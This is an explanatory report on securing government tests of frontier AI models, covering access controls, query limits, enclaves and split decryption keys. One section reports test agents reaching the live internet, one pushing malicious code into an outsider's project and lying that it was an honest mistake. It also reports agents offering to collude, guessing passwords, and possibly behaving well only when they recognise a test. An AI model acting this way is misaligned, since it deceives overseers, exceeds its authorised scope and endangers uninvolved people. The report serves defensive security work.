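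David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports his view that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies involved. A simple calculation supports him. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of losing or misusing a login, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. For a test team of 20 people with the same individual risk, the chance is 2%. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model too, but his only evidence was the ease of the first breach.

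### AISI's test agents reach the open internet

In AISI's cyber tests of 25 to 28 July 2026, only authorised staff used the models, but the models still reached outsiders. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, and the agents' task was to find protected data on them. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, most of them part of one long attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no harm from these actions.

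XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reconstructs that effort from analyses that AISI and Anthropic published in October. The agent first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target took software from a public code-sharing site, and chose a project there without properly checking that the target was connected to it. The project belonged to a developer uninvolved in the test. When an outsider warned that the agent's proposed code was malicious, the agent called it an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. It continued until it ran out of tokens.

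Another agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same task and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. This was a security failure and also damaged the measurement, because the runs were no longer independent.

Such tests commonly ran with open internet access and disabled filters. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them. It has asked METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, for an independent review.

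In the October analyses, newer models showed far less of this behaviour. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Until that is settled, testers shouldn't relax their network controls because a newer model behaves well. AISI has reportedly cut internet access in tests of this kind. Testers also need to check that supposedly closed networks are closed. Anthropic disclosed four testing incidents of its own in 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) links three of them to a misunderstanding that left a test environment online.

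### A procedure for the test team and the developer

The two cases call for different precautions, since one began with a person who had too much access and the other with software that had too much freedom. A government could require all of the following before a developer opens a safeguard-free variant:

1. Name every user. Each person has a separate account, which opens only the variants listed in the agreement. Knowing or guessing another model's location should achieve nothing.
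2. Require a hardware login key, a small device that the user must have at hand to log in. It defeats most password theft, although an insider could still log in and let friends use the session.
3. Vet contractors as thoroughly as staff. The agreement should name each company whose employees may log in, and permission from an earlier job should end with that job.
4. Isolate the test network. The team copies in the tools it needs beforehand. If a test requires a website, the network allows that site and blocks the rest.
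5. Keep live credentials off the test machines. An agent may use or reveal any real password or key that it can read, so a separate system should log in on its behalf.
6. Limit the rate of use, both for each account and for the whole team.
7. Keep complete logs where the agents cannot alter them. The government can record the questions, answers and actions, while the developer records which account was active, when and how much it used.
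8. Set expiry dates. Accounts close automatically when the test ends, and an extension needs fresh approval.

Hurel and colleagues recommend many of these measures, including hardware keys, personnel screening, session logs and automatic expiry. The developer has to enforce most of the account controls, but the government has to build the isolated network and keep credentials off it, because the developer usually cannot see or configure the machines on that network.

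Under this procedure, a team with only ten days for a test may lose one to delayed approvals, so it should complete the vetting and try out the network before the model arrives. Isolation also makes a cyber test less realistic, since real attackers can search the internet and download new tools. A team that works offline may underestimate the model's abilities and should say so in its report. A large local library of tools and documents could partly make up for the lack of internet access.

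The developer can also remove only the safeguards that would interfere with the test, so that a thief would gain less. For example, a team testing cyber capabilities does not need the biology filters turned off. This is harder with a helpful-only model, which has no refusals to leave in place.

### What a query limit can prevent

A thief with a login can copy some of the model's abilities without touching its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. The new model has different weights from the original and may be less capable. But answers from a version without safeguards contain few refusals for the new model to imitate.

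A thief can collect at most the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone closes the account. If a team of five shares a limit of 10 million tokens of answers a day during a ten-day test, a thief could collect at most 100 million tokens. That is a tenth of what a rival would need if training a useful copy took a billion tokens. The billion is an illustrative figure, and the real one depends on the subject and on the model the rival is training.

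A thief who controlled all five accounts from the first day to the last would collect 100 million tokens, 10% of what the rival needs. If each tester has a separate limit of 2 million tokens a day, a thief with one login who goes unnoticed for three days would collect 6 million, or 0.6%.

A theft from METR shows what can happen when an API key has no spending limit. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a machine whose login check had failed. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, received it and used it for three weeks (METR, 2026). The key gave access only to public models, but the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR had no way to limit spending on that kind of key. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, $600,000 would buy 30 billion tokens, 30 times what the imaginary rival needs.

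Even under a query limit, a small number of answers can be dangerous. One set of harmful instructions may fit into a few thousand tokens, and a rival may need far fewer examples to copy a single skill than to copy the whole model. Accounts that show next-word probabilities or the model's reasoning need lower limits, because each answer gives a rival more to learn from.

The limit also has to be high enough for the test. Ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated attacks can use a billion tokens. But agents typically spend many of their tokens on reading, often rereading their own earlier work, so the developer can set a lower limit on the text that the model writes. If the agents run on an isolated network, most of that text can stay there, so the team can have a high limit on using the model and a low limit on exporting text.

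### Signs that the protection is failing

The Mythos group's requests for simple websites looked harmless, but they would stand out in an account reserved for cyber tests. The people watching the logs can compare actual use with a written test plan. They should look into unexpected subjects, logins from new places, one person's account running in two locations, and any activity after the test has ended. An account unused for days is also worth closing, since its owner may not notice a theft.

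Unusual volume is another sign, but testers can get used to it. METR says its large evaluations often produced strange errors, including false warnings that it had reached its limits, so its staff did not recognise the thief's activity. Their dashboard did not show blocked requests to everyone. The developer provided the credits free, so they also received no bill that could have alerted them. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and reduced the number of meaningless warnings.

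The team should watch the test network for traffic to places the task does not require, files or accounts left over from an earlier run, and solved tasks with no record of the expected steps. A monitor should also raise an alarm at the first few password guesses. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 guessed at the test computer's password in six of eight further runs that Anthropic examined. AISI had said in August that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. These statements may be compatible, since an agent can seek more control over a machine without trying to leave it.

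Sensitive records can also end up in places with weaker protection. In May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing METR's public systems. During the same period, an independent researcher found a flaw in METR's public website for viewing test records. The database behind it was supposed to hold only material from less sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included some output from more sensitive ones. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered the flaw. Answers from a model version without safeguards can be as dangerous when stolen from a badly protected database as when a thief gets them by querying the model, so the team should regularly search its ordinary storage for them.

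When a warning appears, the team should close the account or stop the runs before investigating. When AISI stopped its July tests, it also cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. If the alarm is false, the team loses a few hours of testing, which the timetable can allow for.

To test the monitoring, the government and the developer can agree to have someone misuse a test account without warning the people who monitor it. They then measure how long the account stays open after the misuse begins. If it stays open for five days and allows 2 million tokens a day, a real thief could have taken 10 million tokens.

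## Keeping weights and test questions secret from each other

When a government tests a model through an API, its questions reach the developer's servers in readable form, even if the developer promises not to keep them. This does little harm for many tests, but a well-informed question about nuclear weapons can itself reveal a secret. A government could protect such questions by running the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no outside tester that had received readable frontier weights so that it could keep its questions private.

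Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual if both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Government testers often need to see a model's internals, which the developer wants to keep secret. The government, in turn, wants to keep its test questions secret. The developer has no real need to know the questions, but it wants to know that the testers are staying within the agreed limits, and the simplest way to find out is to watch them, which reveals the questions.

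Test questions also need to stay secret even when releasing them would endanger nobody. A model trained on them may do well only because it has seen them before. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into training data for about half of 31 models. Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's promise to keep no records of the questions, so some benchmark makers withhold questions. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and did not send their fully private set through the company's API.

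Hiding the questions from a developer makes it harder for the developer to help. After the organisation now called METR audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. AISI's work with OpenAI on safeguards also depended on telling the company how each attack worked. A government should therefore keep questions secret only when a leak would spoil a test or help an enemy.

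### How a hardware enclave works

Hardware enclaves come from cloud computing, where customers run programs on somebody else's machines. A working enclave prevents the machine's owner from reading a customer's data, or from running a different program and sending back invented results.

The protection begins in the factory, where the chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private key from these numbers. The maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

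Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key, uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An administrator who copies that memory through the machine's ordinary software gets only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk.

Encryption does not protect data from the program using it, and that program could read the weights and send them anywhere. Each party therefore has to know exactly which software is running. When the machine starts, the firmware computes a hash of the next layer of software before passing control to it, and each layer does the same for the next, up to the application. The processor then signs the list of hashes with its private key, and this signed list is the attestation.

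A list of hashes is of little use to someone who doesn't know the correct ones. Engineers solve this with reproducible builds, in which they publish the source code and a build process that gives everyone an identical file with the same hash. A government can rebuild the software itself or ask somebody it trusts to do so. If the software has been swapped for a different version, it takes only one honest rebuilder to expose this by publishing the hash they got.

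Before sending anything, each party gives the enclave a random number to include in the attestation, which proves that the attestation is new. The party then sends its data only if the signature is valid and every hash matches the expected one. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, so the party can encrypt the data for that enclave alone. An administrator who could log in remotely might change the software after the check, so engineers have to remove remote login from the operating system beforehand.

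### A double-blind test

These steps protect one customer from a cloud company, but a model test involves two parties that also want protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each would check the attestation and then send their balance to the enclave.

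Testing a model is harder because some of the code used in the test is secret too. The code that runs the model can reveal its design, and the scoring code can reveal what the government is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Those functions do calculations inside the machine, such as adding two tables of numbers, and cannot send data over a network. A program checks the hidden parts against the list, so each party can approve code it cannot read.

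PySyft, an open-source program, coordinates the whole procedure:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. This gives that party one privilege, the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
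4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party the two have agreed on. It then shuts down.

Hidden code that cannot reach the network can still affect the results that leave the enclave. A dishonest tester could write scoring code that copies pieces of the weights into a table of scores. The developer and the testers should therefore fix the size and format of the results in code that both can read. This shared code can also cap the number of questions, which reassures the developer about the testers' conduct without revealing the questions.

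### The trials in 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, tried an earlier version of the method with staff from AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes this pilot, which was deliberately small and used no secret data or models. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models.

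With everyone on one call, agreeing on and running a five-question test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The enclave took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to receive the files, run the model and return the results. People spent the rest writing, reading and approving code. The pilot also hid less than a real test would need to. AISI could see the model's architecture. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, though not its dataset.

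The next trials used material that both sides wanted to protect. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. The model is small enough to run on a single H100. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts.

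No model had ever processed the MLCommons prompts, which covered subjects such as nuclear and chemical hazards, cyber-attacks and self-harm. Singapore's prompts were designed to draw out content that would be harmful in that country. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights. AVERI's own staff decrypted and graded the answers to the MLCommons prompts.

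But the trials did not follow the full procedure, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Google could not rewrite all of its code to use only approved functions, so AVERI had to accept some that nobody outside Google could check. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds exactly, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation on Google's cloud. AVERI therefore relied on Google for much of the proof that Google could not read AVERI's prompts. That seems acceptable for a safety benchmark, since Google would have risked a scandal for little gain by reading them. A government with weapons secrets should want somebody else to verify the attestation. Every organisation that took part also has authors on the paper, so an independent attempt to break the system would now be more informative than another demonstration.

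An enclave can also help show which model the testers examined. If the approved code computes a hash of the weights as they load, the enclave can include that hash in the signed results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes listing such results in a public registry so users can check that they are using a model that passed. The prototype used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published. For a closed model, such a registry would make it much harder to swap versions after the test, but the developer would also have to run the public service in enclaves.

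### From one processor to a frontier model

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them, or about ten of the newer chips. When a model spans several chips, the chips have to encrypt what they send to one another, and the testers have to check every chip and the equipment that connects them.

Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA article that put the slowdown from confidential computing at less than 5%. Measurements on Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA chips after the H100, broadly support this figure. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found a slowdown of about 3.6% when a large model ran on several chips and gave answers of realistic length. Training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower, entirely because the traffic between them was encrypted.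 At a 5% slowdown, a ten-day test would take about half a day longer. Fine-tuning the model would be slowed somewhat more.

These figures assume that engineers have set up the software well. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Blackwell chips calculate at almost exactly their normal speed in confidential mode, but data has to queue to pass between the protected part of the main processor and the AI chip. Ordinary software for running models is designed to send data while the chip is calculating, so it slows down badly until engineers adapt it.

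The same paper identifies a more serious gap. A customer can combine up to eight Blackwell chips in confidential mode, but the attestation does not cover which software manages the switches between them or how those switches are set to route data. Testers could verify every chip and still not know how data travels between them.

VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts the links among its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, and is the first product to protect a whole rack this way. Even if each AI chip had only as much memory as an H100, the rack would hold nearly six terabytes, which should be enough for a frontier model. Before relying on the system, testers should check whether its attestation now covers the switches. Encryption also leaves the timing of messages visible. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that timing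 patterns in a large cluster could leak information about a model's design.

The tests will also have to become more complex. In the trials, the testers only sent prompts and collected answers, but a simulated cyber-attack also needs target machines and tools. These would have to run inside the enclave or exchange messages with it, so each side would have more code to review. Trask and colleagues already regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

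### What both sides still have to trust

The case for enclaves depends on a cloud company being unable to cheat without the chip maker's help, so everyone has to trust the chip maker. If its signing keys leaked, a thief could make a fake enclave look genuine. The lowest layers of a processor's software are also closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them and compare the hashes. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same version, so a cloud operator cannot install a special one on a single machine. The attestation also records the version, so a tester can refuse one with known flaws.

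The remaining software can have mistakes that defeat the protection without the chip maker's help. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in an enclave system that handles private AI requests for WhatsApp. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the measurement, so an insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used them to run malicious code without changing the hashes that users check. Anyone reviewing an enclave for a model test should ask for a list of everything that enters it after the measurement and an explanation of how the approved code prevents each item from changing what the software does.

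### When the host has the hardware in hand

Several teams showed in 2025 that a person who can attach equipment to a server may be able to read data that an enclave should protect. This contradicts the claim by Trask and colleagues that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. The attacks worked on processors from both AMD and Intel, whose enclaves the 2024 and 2026 trials relied on. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix because it never designed its enclaves to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position.

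A host with enough skill and time may therefore not need the chip maker's help. The enclave still keeps out network intruders and administrators who never touch the machine, but it offers much less protection against the host. The choice of host therefore determines whether the weights or the test questions are at greater risk.

| Who has the machine | What the host might extract | When this makes sense |
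|---|---|---|
| The developer or its cloud company | The questions | A leak would spoil the test but would not help an enemy |
| The government | The weights | The questions are highly secret and the developer accepts the risk |
| A third party | Both | Each side trusts the third party more than it trusts the other |

Putting the enclave on a cloud that already runs the model doesn't add another custodian of the weights. A government that hosts the enclave counts as a custodian for the same reason a cloud company does. Splitting the decryption key among several parties doesn't remove the risk that a custodian poses, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

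Because the attacks require physical access, the developer and the government could guard the server together during a short test. They could seal it, film it and each post a guard for ten days, then wipe it with both sides present. This would be expensive for a permanent service, but for a short test it would cost much less than losing the weights of a frontier model.

### The nuclear agency's alternative

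The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, took a different approach when it began testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024 to see whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment. The agency's experts could ask about secret matters without sending their questions to Anthropic's ordinary servers. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

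Tests like these show the government what help a model can give, but they do not stop ordinary users from asking for it. Anthropic had to block dangerous conversations without learning the secrets that made them dangerous. After a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level low enough to share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a filter that labels conversations as they happen.

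Anthropic and NNSA also had to check the filter without exchanging secrets or users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the filter, and NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then improved the filter and repeated the process.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real use. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those 80, so the test could not rule out a troublesome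 number of false alarms.

The filter raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the filter flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

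This method gave the developer more to act on than an enclave would. A company can learn from a double-blind test that its model answered 40 secret questions about weapons, but it may not know what to block without seeing the questions. Anthropic learned what to look for from NNSA's list. But producing the list required a year of testing and a classified site, and the agency had to decide how much it could safely reveal. Anthropic also cannot tell what the list leaves out.

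The published test has a related weakness, because Anthropic generated the prompts from examples NNSA could share, and the agency's most secret questions may look different. To measure the difference, NNSA could run the filter on those questions in an enclave on one of its own machines and tell Anthropic only the percentage it caught. Anthropic would be risking a copy of the filter, which is probably much smaller than Claude and worth far less to a thief.

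## Dividing the decryption keys among several parties

An enclave protects a model's weights while the model runs, but a government may also want a copy kept in storage for months, such as an emergency reserve. Encryption makes that copy useless to a thief without the key, but the key then becomes as valuable as the weights and much easier to smuggle out. A typical key is 32 bytes, so limits on outgoing data that would slow the theft of a terabyte don't protect it. Threshold key control deals with this by dividing the key so that a set number of parties must act together to use it.

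### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to divide a key among several holders so that a set number of them can recover it together, but any smaller group cannot. Simply cutting the key into pieces would give each holder part of it, and losing one piece would make the rest useless. The paper starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

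Shamir used geometry to split a secret. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. If the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets a different point elsewhere on the line, any two parties can find the secret together, but no party can find it alone.

The calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. With the prime 97, for example, 102 becomes 5. Suppose the secret is 42 and the computer picks a random slope of 15. The line is 42 + 15x, and the shares are:

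- Developer (x = 1): 42 + 15 = 57
- Government (x = 2): 42 + 30 = 72
- Third party (x = 3): 42 + 45 = 87

If the government is unavailable, the developer and the third party can recover the secret from shares one and three. The value rises by 30 over two steps, which is 15 a step. One step back from 57 gives 42. (When a number doesn't divide evenly, the computer multiplies by an inverse. Halving, modulo 97, is the same as multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1.)

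The government cannot learn anything about the secret from its share, 72, alone. If the secret were 10, a slope of 31 would produce the same share, and if it were 50, a slope of 11 would. Each of the 97 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. A real system works the same way with a prime larger than any possible key. To require three parties, it uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

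The parties can also replace their shares without changing the secret. A new line with a slope of 60 gives shares of 5, 65 and 28. A thief who stole the developer's old share, 57, and later the third party's new share, 28, would calculate the wrong secret, 23. Replacing the shares only helps if the holders destroy the old ones, since two old shares still give 42.

Whoever creates the key and splits it into shares sees the whole key, so the parties should do this together on a machine they have all inspected, or inside an enclave.

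### Choosing how many parties must agree

A higher threshold makes the key harder to steal but more likely to be unusable when someone needs it. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting any one party's share, each party has a 5% chance of being unavailable or refusing, and all these events are independent.

| Who must take part | Chance of theft | Chance that the key is unusable |
|---|---|---|
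| One party holding the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two parties | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| The developer and one of the other two | 0.5% | 5.2% |

If each key share independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, and any two of three shares are enough to decrypt, the chance that a thief gets enough shares is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If each party also has an independent 5% chance of failing to take part, the chance that the key is unusable is the same, because at least two parties must be absent to block decryption. With only two shares, both required, the chance of theft falls to 0.05², or 0.25%, but the chance that the key is unusable rises to 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, because either party's absence blocks decryption.

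The last row uses Shamir's suggestion of giving important people more than one share. If the threshold is three, and the developer has two shares while the government and the third party have one each, opening the file requires the developer and at least one of the other two.

These figures hold only if the parties are independent. If a government that holds one share of a two-of-three key can order the third party to hand over another, it can use the key without the developer and so counts as a custodian. The developer may be able to get the third party's share in the same way if it provides most of that party's income. If all three parties store their shares in the same product, and a flaw in it has a 1% chance of exposing every share, the chance of theft rises from 0.7% to 1.7%.

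A divided key also protects only the copy it encrypts, so a thief can still target the developer's own working copies. Developers can divide control internally as well. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing their two-approval rule by splitting the key or by using software that requires both approvals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) suggests that the owner of a dangerous model might, from the start of training, keep the weights inside enclaves where even its own staff could not read them directly.

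### What happens when the weights are decrypted

Divided keys protect weights in storage, but a processor needs the decrypted weights to produce an answer. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for running AI models at the necessary scale and speed. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, such calculations can be up to 100,000 times slower on ordinary processors. At that rate, a one-second answer would take about 28 hours. The project's company, Belfort, is designing a chip that it hopes will be up to 2,000 times faster than those processors, which would still leave a fiftyfold slowdown.

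Once two parties combine their shares on an ordinary server, whoever controls its memory can copy the weights, and nobody needs the key again. The parties should therefore release their shares only to an attested enclave. That would work as follows:

1. The host starts the enclave, and each key-holder checks the attestation for itself.
2. Each key-holder encrypts its share so that only this enclave can read it.
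3. The enclave combines the shares, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.
4. When the work ends, the enclave erases the key and the weights.

Cloud companies' key-management services can already restrict a key's release to enclaves that pass attestation. But if one company stores the whole key, an administrator with enough authority may be able to change the release policy. For this reason, requiring two approvals is a weaker protection than splitting the key into two shares held by different parties.

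The parties can also decrypt without ever assembling the key. In threshold decryption, each party uses its share to do part of the decryption, and a computer combines the partial results. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports a working example with a small statistical model of lymphoma patients. Every site had to take part before anyone could read the combined results. These matched an ordinary calculation to within two trillionths. With an AI model, though, the parties would be decrypting the weights themselves, so the weights would still end up readable in some machine's memory.

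The enclave is the weakest point in the arrangement. The 2025 attacks on AMD and Intel processors showed that a host with the right equipment may be able to read what an enclave should hide. The parties therefore have to agree on who will host the machine as well as who will hold the key shares.

### An emergency reserve copy

A reserve model is for work that would stop without its main model and cannot wait for another supplier. The government would store the reserve model's encrypted weights beside servers that can run it, and the developer, the government and a third party would each hold a share of the decryption key.

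If decryption required both the developer and the government, the developer would have a veto. The reserve would then be useless in two of the emergencies it is meant for: when the developer refuses to help, and when an attack or bankruptcy has left it unable to. Requiring any two of the three parties suits this purpose better because no single party has a veto, although the developer and the third party can together block the government.

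This design gives the third party the deciding vote whenever the developer and the government disagree. A developer will reasonably worry that a government could seize its model with the help of one friendly institution. The agreement should list the events that justify opening the reserve, such as the destruction of the developer's data centres or a refusal to serve during an armed conflict, and name who confirms them. The third party also needs staff on call at night and a budget that neither of the others can cut.

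Each new version of the model needs a new encrypted file, a new key and new shares. The holders should destroy the old shares, because someone may have copied the old file while it was in storage. They should also practise decrypting a harmless file encrypted in the same way, because an absent officer or a forgotten password is probably a more common reason for failure than a deliberate refusal.

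### Joint approval of exports and fine-tuning

Moving a copy of a model abroad or retraining it can create a risk that nobody can undo. If a copy runs on a government's site, the developer may want a say before the government fine-tunes it to refuse fewer requests, and the government may want a say before the developer sends a similar copy to another country.

Both parties should be able to veto exporting or retraining the model. A two-of-two rule fails 9.75% of the time in the earlier example, but failure usually means a delay, which does less harm than an unauthorised export. Each party can approve with a digital signature, and the enclave's software would accept an instruction to export or retrain only if it carries both signatures. For an export, the enclave would re-encrypt the weights so that only one named enclave at the destination could read them.

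The content of a signed instruction matters as much as the number of parties who sign it. An approval for "fine-tuning" could cover anything from teaching the model military abbreviations to training it never to refuse a request. The instruction should therefore include hashes of the training data and code, a limit on the amount of training, and the destination of the resulting model.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the related idea of requiring several parties to approve a training run, which had no prototype and which Ansari rated speculative. One unsolved problem is what to do when a party does not answer. Counting silence as consent would let someone bypass a party by cutting off its communications, while counting it as refusal would let a party block everything by doing nothing. Shamir had already warned that such a veto "can paralyze the activities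 of the group". For exports and retraining, silence should probably count as refusal, with a named deputy for each party and a deadline for decisions.

Joint approval controls only the copy of the weights encrypted under the divided keys. The developer can use any readable copy it keeps elsewhere without approval. Giving a government a veto over the developer's whole business would require a law.

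### Keys that expire unless someone renews them

A developer that places a copy of its model on someone else's machine will want to be able to stop it later. Whoever has the machine can block an "off" signal by unplugging the network cable, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a dead man's switch, which keeps the chip working only if it has recently received permission. The chip produces a random number, the authority signs a licence for that number, and the chip runs until the licence is used up. Each licence works for only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

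A decryption key is only a number, so it cannot expire by itself. Hardware or software has to stop using it and erase it along with the decrypted weights. This requires a clock that the host cannot turn back, or a counter of the calculations the chip has done. Expiry has no effect on weights already copied out of the enclave.

Google sells a working version of this idea. According to Google Cloud, a customer can run Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, in protected virtual machines on a server in its own building. The server has to stay connected to Google over the internet, and if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Only Google has to keep confirming the server, so it could presumably stop the service whenever it wanted. An enemy could do the same by cutting the customer's internet connection. An army that feared losing its model in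 a war would find this arrangement no safer than an API.

Whoever must renew the key has a veto over continued use. If the developer and the government both have to renew it every day, and each has a 5% chance of missing a day, the model will be down for about 36 days a year. If any two of three parties can renew it, the model will be down for fewer than three days a year, but the developer can no longer switch it off alone. A longer interval between renewals makes accidental shutdowns rarer, but it gives someone who steals the machine more time to use the model. A 30-day interval might suit a guarded government site, but a machine near a battlefield would need a much shorter one.

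### The Clipper chip and nuclear dual keys

The United States government tried dividing keys between two agencies with the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. *Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 paper by Denning and Smid, describes the system. Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

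Every chip had its own 80-bit key, which the programming facility split into two components, each useless without the other. NIST kept one and an office of the Treasury Department kept the other. When investigators had authority for a wiretap, officers from both agencies brought the components on disks to a special processor, which combined them. The investigators had to erase the key by the end of the authorised period and send both agencies confirmation. A planned automated version was supposed to let investigators start decrypting within two hours of showing both agencies their authority, a useful target for anyone designing an emergency reserve.

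The cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way around the system without stealing either key component. Each encrypted message carried a field that officials needed for decryption, protected by a 16-bit checksum. Using a prototype card with a related chip, Blaze showed that a sender could test fake fields on the card until it accepted one, which would take about 65,000 tries and 42 minutes on average. If the sender then transmitted that field with a message, the recipient's device would accept it, but the government couldn't use it to decrypt the message. Denning and Smid replied that this was too slow for telephone calls and that finished cards could lock after too many bad attempts. An attacker who wanted a model's weights would likewise look for a way around the divided key, perhaps through the enclave's software or the developer's other copies of the weights.

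The public distrusted the plan from the start. The February 1994 Federal Register notice adopting the voluntary standard recorded complaints from 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals that the government had proposed it without announcing the details. According to Crypto Museum, only one product, an AT&T telephone encryptor, contained the chip before the chip was withdrawn.

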